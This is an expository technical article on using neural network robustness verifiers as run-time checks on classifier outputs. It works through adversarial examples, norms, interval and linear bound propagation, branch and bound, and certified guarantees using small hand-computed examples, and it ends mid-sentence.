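# Neural network verifiers as run-time checks on classifications

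## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the run-time check

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a stated property for every input in a given region. For a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs into classes, the property is usually stability, meaning that no small change to a given input would alter the answer. Engineers mostly run verifiers on test data to evaluate a network before deploying it. A run-time check instead runs a verifier on each input the deployed classifier receives, before anyone uses the answer. The system releases the answer if the proof succeeds, and otherwise withholds it or attaches a warning.

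### Scores, classes and the decision boundary

A classifier takes a list of numbers, computes one score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, the list holds 784 brightness values and the network computes ten scores, one per digit. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) represents the network as a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, with n input values and m classes. The class of an input x is the index i at which f(x)ᵢ is largest.

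Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the top two scores tie and the answer changes from one class to another. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the input is just beside the boundary or far from it.

The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute for knowing the distance. In the best-known demonstration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each input value of a panda photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. According to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the pictures, the network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence,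 though a human sees no difference. The altered copy is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong.

Finding the change took little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated how the network's error would respond to each input value (the gradient of the cost J with respect to the input x), kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every input value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. The resulting change is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

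More than a decade of research on defences has not eliminated adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0% under a battery of strong attacks that could shift each colour value by at most 8/255. They also point out that testing by attack can overstate a network's robustness but never understate it, because a better attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. A verifier is meant to rule out that possibility by proving that no attack of a given size can succeed.

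### How large is a small change?

A norm measures how small a change to an input is. Two norms matter most here. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

The choice of norm can reverse which of two changes counts as larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. The shift across the whole image is therefore much smaller than the single-value change in ℓ∞, but larger in ℓ2.

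Whoever sets up a check must fix a norm and an attack budget, written ε, the largest change the check is meant to cover. The network is locally robust at an input x if every input within ε of x receives the same class as x:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

An input x′ that breaks the condition is a counterexample. The robustness radius of x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. The network is locally robust at x if ε is smaller than this radius, and not if ε is larger.

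### A case simple enough to do by hand

With two classes and a linear classifier, no verifier is necessary. Such a classifier computes one number, w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and answers with one class if the number is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is a flat surface, the set of points where w·x + b = 0. As *DeepFool* (2015), a paper on computing minimal attacks, sets out, the robustness radius in ℓ2 is simply the distance from x to that surface,

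|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

and the smallest change that reaches the boundary is a straight step at right angles to it.

If w = (3, 4) and b = −10, then ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5. The input (4, 2) scores 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, and its radius is 10/5 = 2. The nearest boundary point is (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0.

In ℓ∞ the attacker may move every value by the full ε at once, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here that sum is 7, so the ℓ∞ radius of (4, 2) is 10/7, or about 1.43. The same arithmetic for a few more inputs, with ε set at 0.5:

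| Input | Score | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius | Locally robust at ε = 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 2) | 10 | 2.00 | 1.43 | in both norms |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | in ℓ2 only |
| (2, 1.5) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | in neither |
| (1.7, 1.1) | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 | in neither |

The classifier has two inputs, and small changes would fool it more easily if it had hundreds. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that if a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, an ℓ∞ change of size ε can move the score by εmn. This effect grows with n even though the ℓ∞ size of the change stays the same. With 784 inputs and an average weight of 0.1, a shift of 0.01 in every input can move the score by 0.78. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images. When each pixel was shifted by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified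 99%.

A deep network's decision boundary bends, so no such formula gives the radius. Instead, a verifier often finds a certified radius, a distance that it has proved to be no larger than the true radius.

### Grading a network and judging one input

Most work with verifiers is offline: an engineer runs the verifier on a finished network for each input in a fixed test set and reports a percentage. The field's annual competition follows this pattern. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical task as one network, one input image, one ε and one time limit. The verifier proves the property, produces a counterexample, or reaches no result. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the share of inputs that a complete verifier certifies. Verified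 robust accuracy is stricter, because it counts an input only if the network also classifies it correctly.

Network designers care about the percentage of inputs on which a network passes. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) remarks that they typically take no interest in the region around any single input. But only that region matters to someone about to act on one answer. If a network passes on 90% of test images, they can't tell from that figure whether it would pass on the current image.

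Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, put the difference in a formula. Let C(x) be 1 if the verifier proves the network robust at x, and 0 otherwise. Offline verification estimates the expected value of C(x) by averaging it over a test set D:

E[C(x)] ≈ (1/|D|) · Σ C(x), summed over the x in D.

The estimate is reliable only if the inputs the network receives in use come from the same distribution as the test set. Inputs change as cameras age and the weather varies, and an attacker picks inputs because they are unlike the ones the engineer tried. Online verification computes C(x) for each input x as it arrives, so it needs no assumption about the distribution x came from.

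Certified robustness seems to carry over to new kinds of data in some settings but not in others, and a test-set score does not show which setting applies. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) used digits whose colour was related to the label differently in the training and test data. Accuracy and average certified radius both fell sharply on the test data. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) used other image collections and found that a considerable part of the certified robustness carried over to a kind of image the network had not seen. Both studies used randomized smoothing, which certifies an input statistically by classifying many noisy copies of it, so neither is direct evidence about the verifiers discussed here.

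The average can be unreliable even without any deliberate shift. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 the certified share averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao then split their 100 test inputs into halves to check whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlations were at least 0.96 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks had to sort by whether they showed frost. Chance probably explains some of that weak correlation, since there were only ten networks and fifty images per half. But a buyer who picks a network for its high certified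 score on a small test set is relying on the same kind of number.

The idea of running a verifier on live inputs predates its name. Verifiers were first used to evaluate networks before deployment. In 2017, Wong and Kolter presented a method for training provably robust networks in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They said the same procedure could also be run on previously unseen inputs, where it would flag every adversarial example within the budget. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) made run-time checking their whole proposal in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. Their method estimates the robustness radius of each incoming input and rejects the input if the radius is too small. They say they were the first to validate inputs by observing the radius, which is a narrower claim than being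 the first to check live inputs with a verifier.

### The check, step by step

The network computes scores for an input x, and these determine the predicted class. The verifier then tries to prove that the network assigns the same class to every input within a distance ε of x, where ε is chosen beforehand by the engineers. If the verifier finds a proof, that proof is a certificate, and the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the system flags the input.

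In the design Lorenz and colleagues describe, the classifier then abstains, giving no classification, and a fallback takes over. The fallback may be a person, a simpler program or a safe stop, and it usually uses more resources than the classifier. A milder design sends the answer on with a warning.

The check does not use the correct class, which is unknown at run time. It therefore tests only whether the classifier's answer is stable, and Wong and Kolter acknowledge that a stable answer can be wrong.

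The run-time check can catch an attack because the original input is a neighbour of the altered one and has a different class. In an example from the table above, an attacker takes the point (2, 1.5), which the linear classifier gets right, and moves it 0.5 across the boundary to (1.7, 1.1), where the classifier assigns the other class. The system receives only the second point, but the original still lies within 0.5 of it. No verifier can therefore correctly prove, at ε = 0.5 in ℓ2, that all neighbours of (1.7, 1.1) share its class.

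That argument requires the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never declares a non-robust input robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier always determines whether an input is robust if given enough time, but in the worst case that time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes answer "unknown" about robust inputs. The difference matters less at run time, because a complete verifier that reaches its deadline also answers "unknown".

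### Three reasons for a failed check

An input may fail the check because someone attacked it, like (1.7, 1.1) in the example. It may also fail because it naturally lies close to the boundary, like (2, 1.5), whose radius of 0.4 is less than the budget of 0.5. Every useful classifier has such inputs, because its answer must change somewhere. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) likewise states that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere. Finally, an input may fail because the verifier is too weak. If a verifier could prove stability only out to 0.3 around (4, 2), that input would fail even though its true radius is 2, four times the budget.

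A false alarm is a flag on an untampered input that the classifier got right. An input's natural closeness to a decision boundary can cause one, and so can a weak verifier. Either can also cause a useful flag by accident, when the classifier has misclassified an untampered input and the failed check stops the error from going further.

A system can distinguish some of these causes afterwards. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the verifier's weakness was not the cause, because an input within ε does receive another class. It is harder to tell whether an input was attacked or is naturally close to the boundary. The points (2, 1.5) and (1.7, 1.1) both lie within 0.5 of the boundary, and nothing in either input shows whether an attacker moved it there.

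## How a verifier tests the surroundings of one input

How often a verifier fails to prove that a robust input is robust depends on how it reasons about the region around that input. It has to cover the whole region with one argument, because there are too many points to run the network on each. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that even if each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to try.

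### The query

Verifiers usually work with the margin between the class c that the network predicts for the input x and some other class t. At a nearby input x′, the margin is f(x′)_c − f(x′)_t, the score for c minus the score for t. The verifier checks whether any x′ within ε of x has a margin of zero or less. Such an x′ is a counterexample, even if the two classes only tie. If the smallest margin in the region is positive for every other class, the network is locally robust at x.

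A classifier of ten digits has nine margins to check, one for each rival to the predicted digit. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) reduce these to a single number by adding layers to the end of the network that output the smallest margin. The verifier then only has to find the sign of that output's minimum over the surroundings of the input.

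A positive lower bound is enough for the check, so the verifier does not need to find the exact minimum. A lower bound is a number that the verifier has proved to be no larger than the minimum. If the lower bound is negative, the true minimum could still have either sign, and the query remains undecided.

Research papers that grade a network usually write the query with the correct label, where a deployed check uses c. For images, the region in these papers is also often slightly smaller than the full set of points within ε, because a changed pixel must still hold a valid brightness. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) specifies a brightness between 0 and 1.

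### A network small enough to follow by hand

Most of the methods below target networks that alternate linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each. A nonlinear activation function then transforms each result. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without activation functions, the whole network would be linear, and the radius formula for linear classifiers would apply.

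A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods differ:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

m = h₁ − h₂

The numbers h₁ and h₂ are the scores of classes A and B, and m is the margin of A over B. At the input (1, 0.5), the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the network outputs A with a margin of 1. Suppose the check uses the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.4. Then x₁ can range from 0.6 to 1.4, and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.9.

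Over this region z₁ ranges from 0.7 to 2.3, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged and h₁ is x₁ + x₂. A ReLU is stable if its input is always positive, as here, or never positive, in which case its output is always zero. The second ReLU is unstable because z₂ ranges from −0.3 to 1.3 and can be on either side of zero. Verification is difficult only because some ReLUs are unstable.

A small region helps because it leaves most ReLUs stable. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. Their verifier normally computes the range of each ReLU's input over the small region around the image. When they had it compute the ranges over all possible images instead, the average number of branches it explored per image rose from about 2 to about 650.

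### Exact solving

An exact solver treats each unstable ReLU as a choice between two cases. In the example there is one such choice.

- If z₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0.1, the margin is at least 0.2.
- If z₂ < 0, then h₂ = 0, and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7.

The smallest margin is therefore 0.2, which the network reaches at (1, 0.1), among other points. This is positive, so the network is robust at (1, 0.5) for ε = 0.4. For other values of ε, the same argument gives a minimum margin of 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero at the true robustness radius, ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.6 the region includes the counterexample (1, −0.1), where the scores are 0.9 and 1.1 and the network outputs B.

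With n unstable ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) deals with prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, which had 300 ReLUs each and so too many combinations to list. Its verifier is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. The conditions here describe a counterexample: the input lies in the region, every layer computes what it should, and the output violates the property.

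Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows the output to be wrong for the input. It starts with values that satisfy the linear equations, then repairs violations one at a time. A violation is either a variable outside its permitted range or a ReLU whose output is wrong for its input. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs are not enough, and it backtracks if a case leads to a contradiction. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, it returns SAT, and those values contain a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, it returns UNSAT, which means the property holds.

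Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice as a variable that must be 0 or 1. In the encoding that Tjeng and colleagues use, the unstable ReLU in the example becomes:

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z₂, h₂ ≤ 1.3a, h₂ ≤ z₂ + 0.3(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces h₂ to equal z₂, and setting a = 0 forces it to be zero. The numbers 1.3 and 0.3 come from the range of z₂. A stable ReLU needs no such variable, so the solver's work depends on how many ReLUs the verifier can show to be stable beforehand. Tjeng and colleagues check for stability in stages, using a quick method for every ReLU and a slower, more precise one only where the input's sign is still uncertain.

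The verifier then adds the condition m ≤ 0 and passes all the conditions to a general-purpose solver. The network is robust exactly when the conditions have no solution. Using this method on one MNIST classifier, again at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others.

Exact solving is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the remaining methods give up some precision for speed.

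### Interval bounds

The cheapest method replaces every number in the network with a range. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| means the weights with their minus signs removed. A ReLU is even simpler, because it never reverses the order of two numbers: the verifier applies it to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

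In the example both inputs have half-width 0.4, so z₁ and z₂ have half-width 0.8. This gives 0.7 to 2.3 for h₁ and 0 to 1.3 for h₂. The margin is smallest if h₁ is at its lowest and h₂ at its highest:

m ≥ 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6.

The bound is negative, so the verifier must return "unknown", although the exact minimum is 0.2. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats the scores h₁ and h₂ as independent, even though both depend on x₁. The score h₁ reaches 0.7 only if x₁ = 0.6, while h₂ reaches 1.3 only if x₁ = 1.4, so no single input produces both values. Here the bound is 0.8 below the exact minimum, which is exactly the width of x₁'s range.

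Such losses build up from layer to layer, and interval bounds are often loose on networks that weren't trained to keep them tight. Gowal and colleagues showed that such training can make the bounds much tighter.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU's output between two straight lines instead of two numbers, which keeps the connection to the inputs that interval bounds lose. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN. DeepPoly, the verifier of Singh and colleagues, uses the same kind of lines.

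The unstable ReLU in the example needs a line that lies above it for every z₂ from −0.3 to 1.3. The tightest one joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range, (−0.3, 0) and (1.3, 1.3). Its slope is 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125, so

h₂ ≤ 0.8125(z₂ + 0.3).

The first ReLU is stable and needs no approximation. Substituting both into the margin gives an expression in the inputs alone:

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) = 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375.

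This is a linear function, so the verifier can find its minimum as it would for a linear classifier. At (1, 0.5) its value is 0.85. An ℓ∞ change of 0.4 can lower it by 0.4 times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The margin is therefore at least 0.05, so the verifier has proved robustness, which it could not do with intervals. For the ℓ2 norm, the verifier would use the length of the weight vector instead of the sum.

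In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes backwards from the output, starting with the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU layer's outputs. It replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative, which turns the margin into a weighted sum of the values one layer earlier. It repeats this until only the inputs are left. The lines depend on the range of each ReLU's input, so the verifier has to bound those ranges beforehand by applying the same procedure to each layer in turn, starting from the first.

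A verifier can prove more by bounding the margin directly than by bounding the two scores separately. Singh and colleagues work through a small network in which one score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. Because those ranges overlap, they don't establish which score is higher. But the first score is x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and the second is x₁₀, where x₉ and x₁₀ are outputs of the last ReLU layer. Their difference is x₉ + 1. Since x₉ is never negative, the first score always leads by at least 1.

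The worked example used only an upper line, because h₂ enters the margin with a minus sign. A ReLU that enters with a plus sign needs a line below it, which can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. CROWN and DeepPoly use slope 1 if the range of the ReLU's input reaches at least as far above zero as below it, and slope 0 otherwise, which leaves the smallest gap between line and ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with an earlier method that gave the upper and lower lines the same slope. The rule raised the average certified radius in ℓ∞ from 0.0082 to 0.0100 on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 units, and by 26% on a larger CIFAR-10 network.

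A later refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes for each query. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain that every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. The verifier can therefore improve the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any point, because stopping early loosens the bound but keeps it valid. Zhang and colleagues also give enclosing lines for other activation functions, including tanh, sigmoid and arctan.

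If a solver may set the variable a in the mixed-integer encoding to any value from 0 to 1, the four conditions on h₂ describe a triangle whose top edge is the upper line from the linear bounds above. The exact method differs only in requiring a to be 0 or 1.

### Branch and bound

At ε = 0.45, the linear bound for the example is −0.10, while the exact minimum is 0.10. Linear bounds alone cannot close this gap, so the verifier closes it by dividing the region at the unstable ReLU and bounding each part separately.

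- Where z₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.10.
- Where z₂ ≤ 0, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.60.

Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust on both parts and therefore on the whole region. Each split removes an approximation, because a ReLU that was unstable over the whole region is stable in each part.

In general, the verifier keeps a list of unsettled parts. It takes one, splits it, computes a lower bound for each piece and discards the pieces with a positive bound. When the list is empty, the verifier has a proof. If every unstable ReLU in a piece has been split and the minimum there is still negative, the point where it occurs is a counterexample. Given enough time, the procedure always finds a proof or a counterexample, so it is complete. Bunel and colleagues showed that earlier exact methods, including Reluplex, are special cases of branch and bound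 that differ in how they compute bounds and choose splits.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. At ε = 0.4, interval bounds gave the example a margin of at least −0.6. If the verifier cuts the range of x₁ into eight equal slices, interval bounds give a margin of at least 0.1 on every slice, which proves that the margin is positive throughout the range. This works well with a few inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so verifiers for images usually split ReLUs instead.

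The choice of which ReLU to split next has a large effect on the number of branches a verifier needs. Wang and colleagues tested two rules for this choice with the same bounding method on a CIFAR-10 benchmark. On one network, the method needed about 510,000 branches per query with the first rule and 208,000 with the second.

Their main contribution concerns information that a split creates and that ordinary linear bounds ignore. The bound of 0.60 above comes from the corner (0.55, 0.05) of the region. At that corner z₂ is 0.5, so the corner does not belong to the part where z₂ ≤ 0 at all. β-CROWN corrects for this by adding a term β·z₂ to the margin, where β is zero or more. Within the part, z₂ is never positive, so the extra term can only lower the total, and any lower bound on the total is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1 the total is

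(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁,

which is at least 1.10. That is the exact minimum for the part. As with the slopes, every permitted value of β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for a good one and stop at any time.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with adjustable slopes, branch and bound over ReLUs, and β terms that account for the splits. It processes many parts at once on a graphics processor. It won the verification competition in 2021, and Ladner and colleagues report that it placed first again in 2026. By then it also used extra constraints to tighten the bounds and switched to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. Vibecheck, which placed second, also combines bound propagation, mixed-integer solving, and branch and bound.

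### A weaker verifier raises more alarms

For the worked example, the lower bounds on the margin from the three basic methods are as follows.

| ε | Interval bound | Linear bound | Exact minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.20 (proved) | 0.60 (proved) | 0.60 (robust) |
| 0.30 | −0.20 (unknown) | 0.35 (proved) | 0.40 (robust) |
| 0.40 | −0.60 (unknown) | 0.05 (proved) | 0.20 (robust) |
| 0.45 | −0.80 (unknown) | −0.10 (unknown) | 0.10 (robust) |
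| 0.60 | −1.40 (unknown) | −0.55 (unknown) | −0.20 (counterexample) |

Interval bounds can prove robustness for this input for ε up to 0.25, linear bounds up to about 0.417, and exact solving up to the true radius of 0.5. A run-time check with ε = 0.3 would therefore flag the input if it used interval bounds but release the answer if it used linear bounds.

Each method's bound is at or below the exact minimum, so a positive bound means that the exact minimum is positive too. A weak verifier understates the radius and flags more inputs, but it never passes an input that is not robust. An engineer can therefore replace a slow verifier with a faster one without letting more non-robust inputs through, although the rate of false alarms will be higher.

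The size of that drawback varies greatly across real networks. Wang and colleagues ran several verifiers on the same 1,000 test images per network. In the table below, the column for plain linear bounds covers CROWN and DeepPoly, and the branch-and-bound column shows β-CROWN. The last column is an upper limit on any sound verifier's score, which they obtained by attacking the network.

| Network | Linear bounds | Branch and bound | Upper limit |
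| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 71.1% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 units | 16.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The percentages are verified robust accuracy. For the small convolutional MNIST network, the gap between 15.8% and 72.7% means that at least 569 of the 1,000 images were correctly classified and provably robust, but plain linear bounds could not certify them. A run-time check built on those bounds would raise a false alarm on each of these images. For the residual network, the choice of verifier makes little difference because about three quarters of the images cannot be certified by any sound verifier at that ε.

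Liu and colleagues compared the quick, incomplete verifier's radii with the exact ones on a small MNIST network with 100 neurons. Excluding inputs for which the quick verifier certified nothing, its radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. On their larger convolutional network, several days of computation did not produce the exact radii, so they could not measure how far the quick verifier's radii fell short. This is normal for sizeable networks, and it means an engineer sees the alarms but can't tell how many of them a better verifier would remove.

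### What the verifier returns

A verifier's run can end in a proof, a counterexample, an answer of "unknown" or a timeout. The annual competition gives ten points for a correct proof, ten for a valid counterexample and none for the other two. A run-time check treats any result except a proof as a failure. Gowal and colleagues followed the same rule when they graded networks. If an exact solver ran for ten minutes on an image without reaching an answer, and a weaker method then failed too, they counted the image as open to attack.

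The three unsuccessful results give different information. A counterexample rules out a weak verifier as the cause of the failure, puts an upper limit on the robustness radius and identifies the rival class. A system could pass this information to its fallback, so that a person checking a doubtful 4 would know that a small change turns it into a 9. Anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample, unlike a claim of robustness, by running the network on it. The competition's organisers do this with each counterexample that a tool submits.

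"Unknown" means an incomplete verifier finished its calculation and the bound was not positive. Running the same calculation for longer would not change the result, so the system would need a tighter method, such as branch and bound.

After a timeout, by contrast, more time may well help. Tjeng and colleagues note that users of a complete verifier can settle more queries by extending the limit. In a deployed system, the same input may therefore pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow or busy one. Wang and colleagues point out that branch and bound yields a valid lower bound whenever it stops, namely the lowest bound among the parts it still has. This bound usually rises as the search continues, and if it is already positive, the proof is complete.

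### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

Each of these methods checks a single value of ε, so researchers generally repeat the check at different values to find a certified radius. Zhang and colleagues explain that linear bounds give no direct formula for the radius because the lines depend on the ranges of the ReLU inputs, which change with ε.

The usual procedure is a binary search. Liu and colleagues keep two numbers, a low one at which the verifier has succeeded (zero to begin with) and a high one at which it has failed or which is simply a large starting value. They test the midpoint. If the verifier succeeds there, the midpoint becomes the new low number, and otherwise it becomes the new high one. They stop when the two numbers are close enough and report the low one. Starting from a high value of 1 and using linear bounds, the search on the worked example goes like this:

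| Call | ε tested | Lower bound on margin | Result | Remaining interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.250 | unknown | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.500 | proved | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 | proved | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | −0.063 | unknown | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | 0.031 | proved | 0.40625 to 0.4375 |
| 6 | 0.421875 | −0.016 | unknown | 0.40625 to 0.421875 |

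After six calls the certified radius is 0.406, and further calls would bring it towards 0.417. Each call halves the interval. Liu and colleagues started with an interval of 0.256 and wanted an accuracy of 0.001, which takes eight calls.

The low number is a distance at which the verifier found a proof, so it is a certified radius no matter how weak the verifier is. The high number is an upper limit on the true radius if the verifier is complete and has time to finish. Otherwise, it is only a distance at which the verifier failed to find a proof. Mixed-integer programming can avoid the search, because the solver can directly minimise the distance to a differently classified input.

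A run-time check with a fixed ε does not need the six calls above, because one call is enough to check whether the radius is larger than ε. With ε = 0.4, for example, a single call at 0.4 returns a bound of 0.05, and the system releases the answer. Liu and colleagues likewise note that their method needs one call per new input once they have chosen a threshold. The radius itself is useful earlier, when an engineer compares many inputs to decide where the threshold should be.

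### Searching for a counterexample first

Many verifiers begin by attacking the input, because a single counterexample settles the query and looking for one takes far less work than a proof. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) explains that a lower bound on the margin has to hold for the entire region, while the margin at any one point in the region is an upper bound on the minimum. Rough methods are therefore good enough for the search.

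The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the margin and moves the point back into the region whenever it leaves. In the worked example, the margin near (1, 0.5) is 2x₂, so only lowering x₂ reduces it. At ε = 0.6, a single full step down in x₂ reaches the counterexample (1, −0.1).

In the 2026 competition, a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple ran PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returned "unknown" if all three failed. NNV also searched for counterexamples before attempting a proof, by running the network on a fixed number of sample points. In some of their tests, Wang and colleagues did not run the verifiers on images for which a 200-step PGD attack had already found a counterexample.

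In a run-time check, the search for counterexamples only saves time and never changes which answers the system releases. It saves the most time if many incoming inputs have counterexamples and a complete verifier would otherwise run until its deadline on them. If most inputs are robust by a wide margin, it makes more sense to try a quick linear bound first and attack only the inputs that fail it.

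Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an 8 on which PGD, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no counterexample at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found one, which the network classified as a 2. At least one competition tool, SobolBox, nevertheless returns UNSAT based on an incomplete search. It samples the region, refines the most promising points, and reports that the property holds if the outputs it has computed stay clear of a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so a run-time check could not treat them as certificates.

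## What a passed or failed check proves

A certificate covers the inputs near the one the classifier received. When tampering is a concern, the original input also matters, but the system never sees it. If the attacker's change was small enough, the original is one of those nearby inputs, so the certificate covers it too.

### The guarantee

Suppose an attacker moves an input x by at most ε, and the system receives the result, x′. If x′ passes a sound check at radius ε, the pass proves that the network gives every input within ε of x′ the same class as x′. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is one of those inputs, and the attack did not change the network's answer.

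Conversely, if a change of at most ε altered the answer, x is a counterexample at x′, as in the earlier example of (1.7, 1.1). A sound check therefore flags every attack within ε that changes the answer.

This argument depends only on a sound verifier and a limit on the size of the attacker's change. It holds regardless of how the engineers trained the network or how the attacker found the change, even if the attacker has copies of the network and the verifier and can search for years.

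Wong and Kolter gave an early formal statement of what a passed check proves. If their lower bound on the margin is positive for the predicted class, the input cannot be a misclassified, slightly altered copy of an example that the network classifies correctly.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove the result for the whole system of classifier and check. They write ⊥ for abstaining and define

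F⊥(x′) = F(x′) if C(x′) = 1, and ⊥ otherwise,

where F is the classifier and C(x′) is 1 when the verifier finds a certificate. Their theorem is that if F⊥(x′) is not ⊥, then x′ is not an adversarial example. They point out that "purifying" an input before the classifier receives it gives no such assurance.

### Flags that an attacker can force

An attacker who cannot change an answer may still be able to stop the system from giving one. Take the linear classifier from the first section, with w = (3, 4) and b = −10, and a check at ε = 0.5 in ℓ2. The input (3, 1) has a radius of 0.60, so it passes. If an attacker moves it 0.5 straight towards the boundary, to (2.7, 0.6), the score falls to 0.5 and the radius to 0.10, so the check fails even though the class is unchanged.

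The triangle inequality shows which inputs are safe from this. Let z be any input within ε of x′. Then

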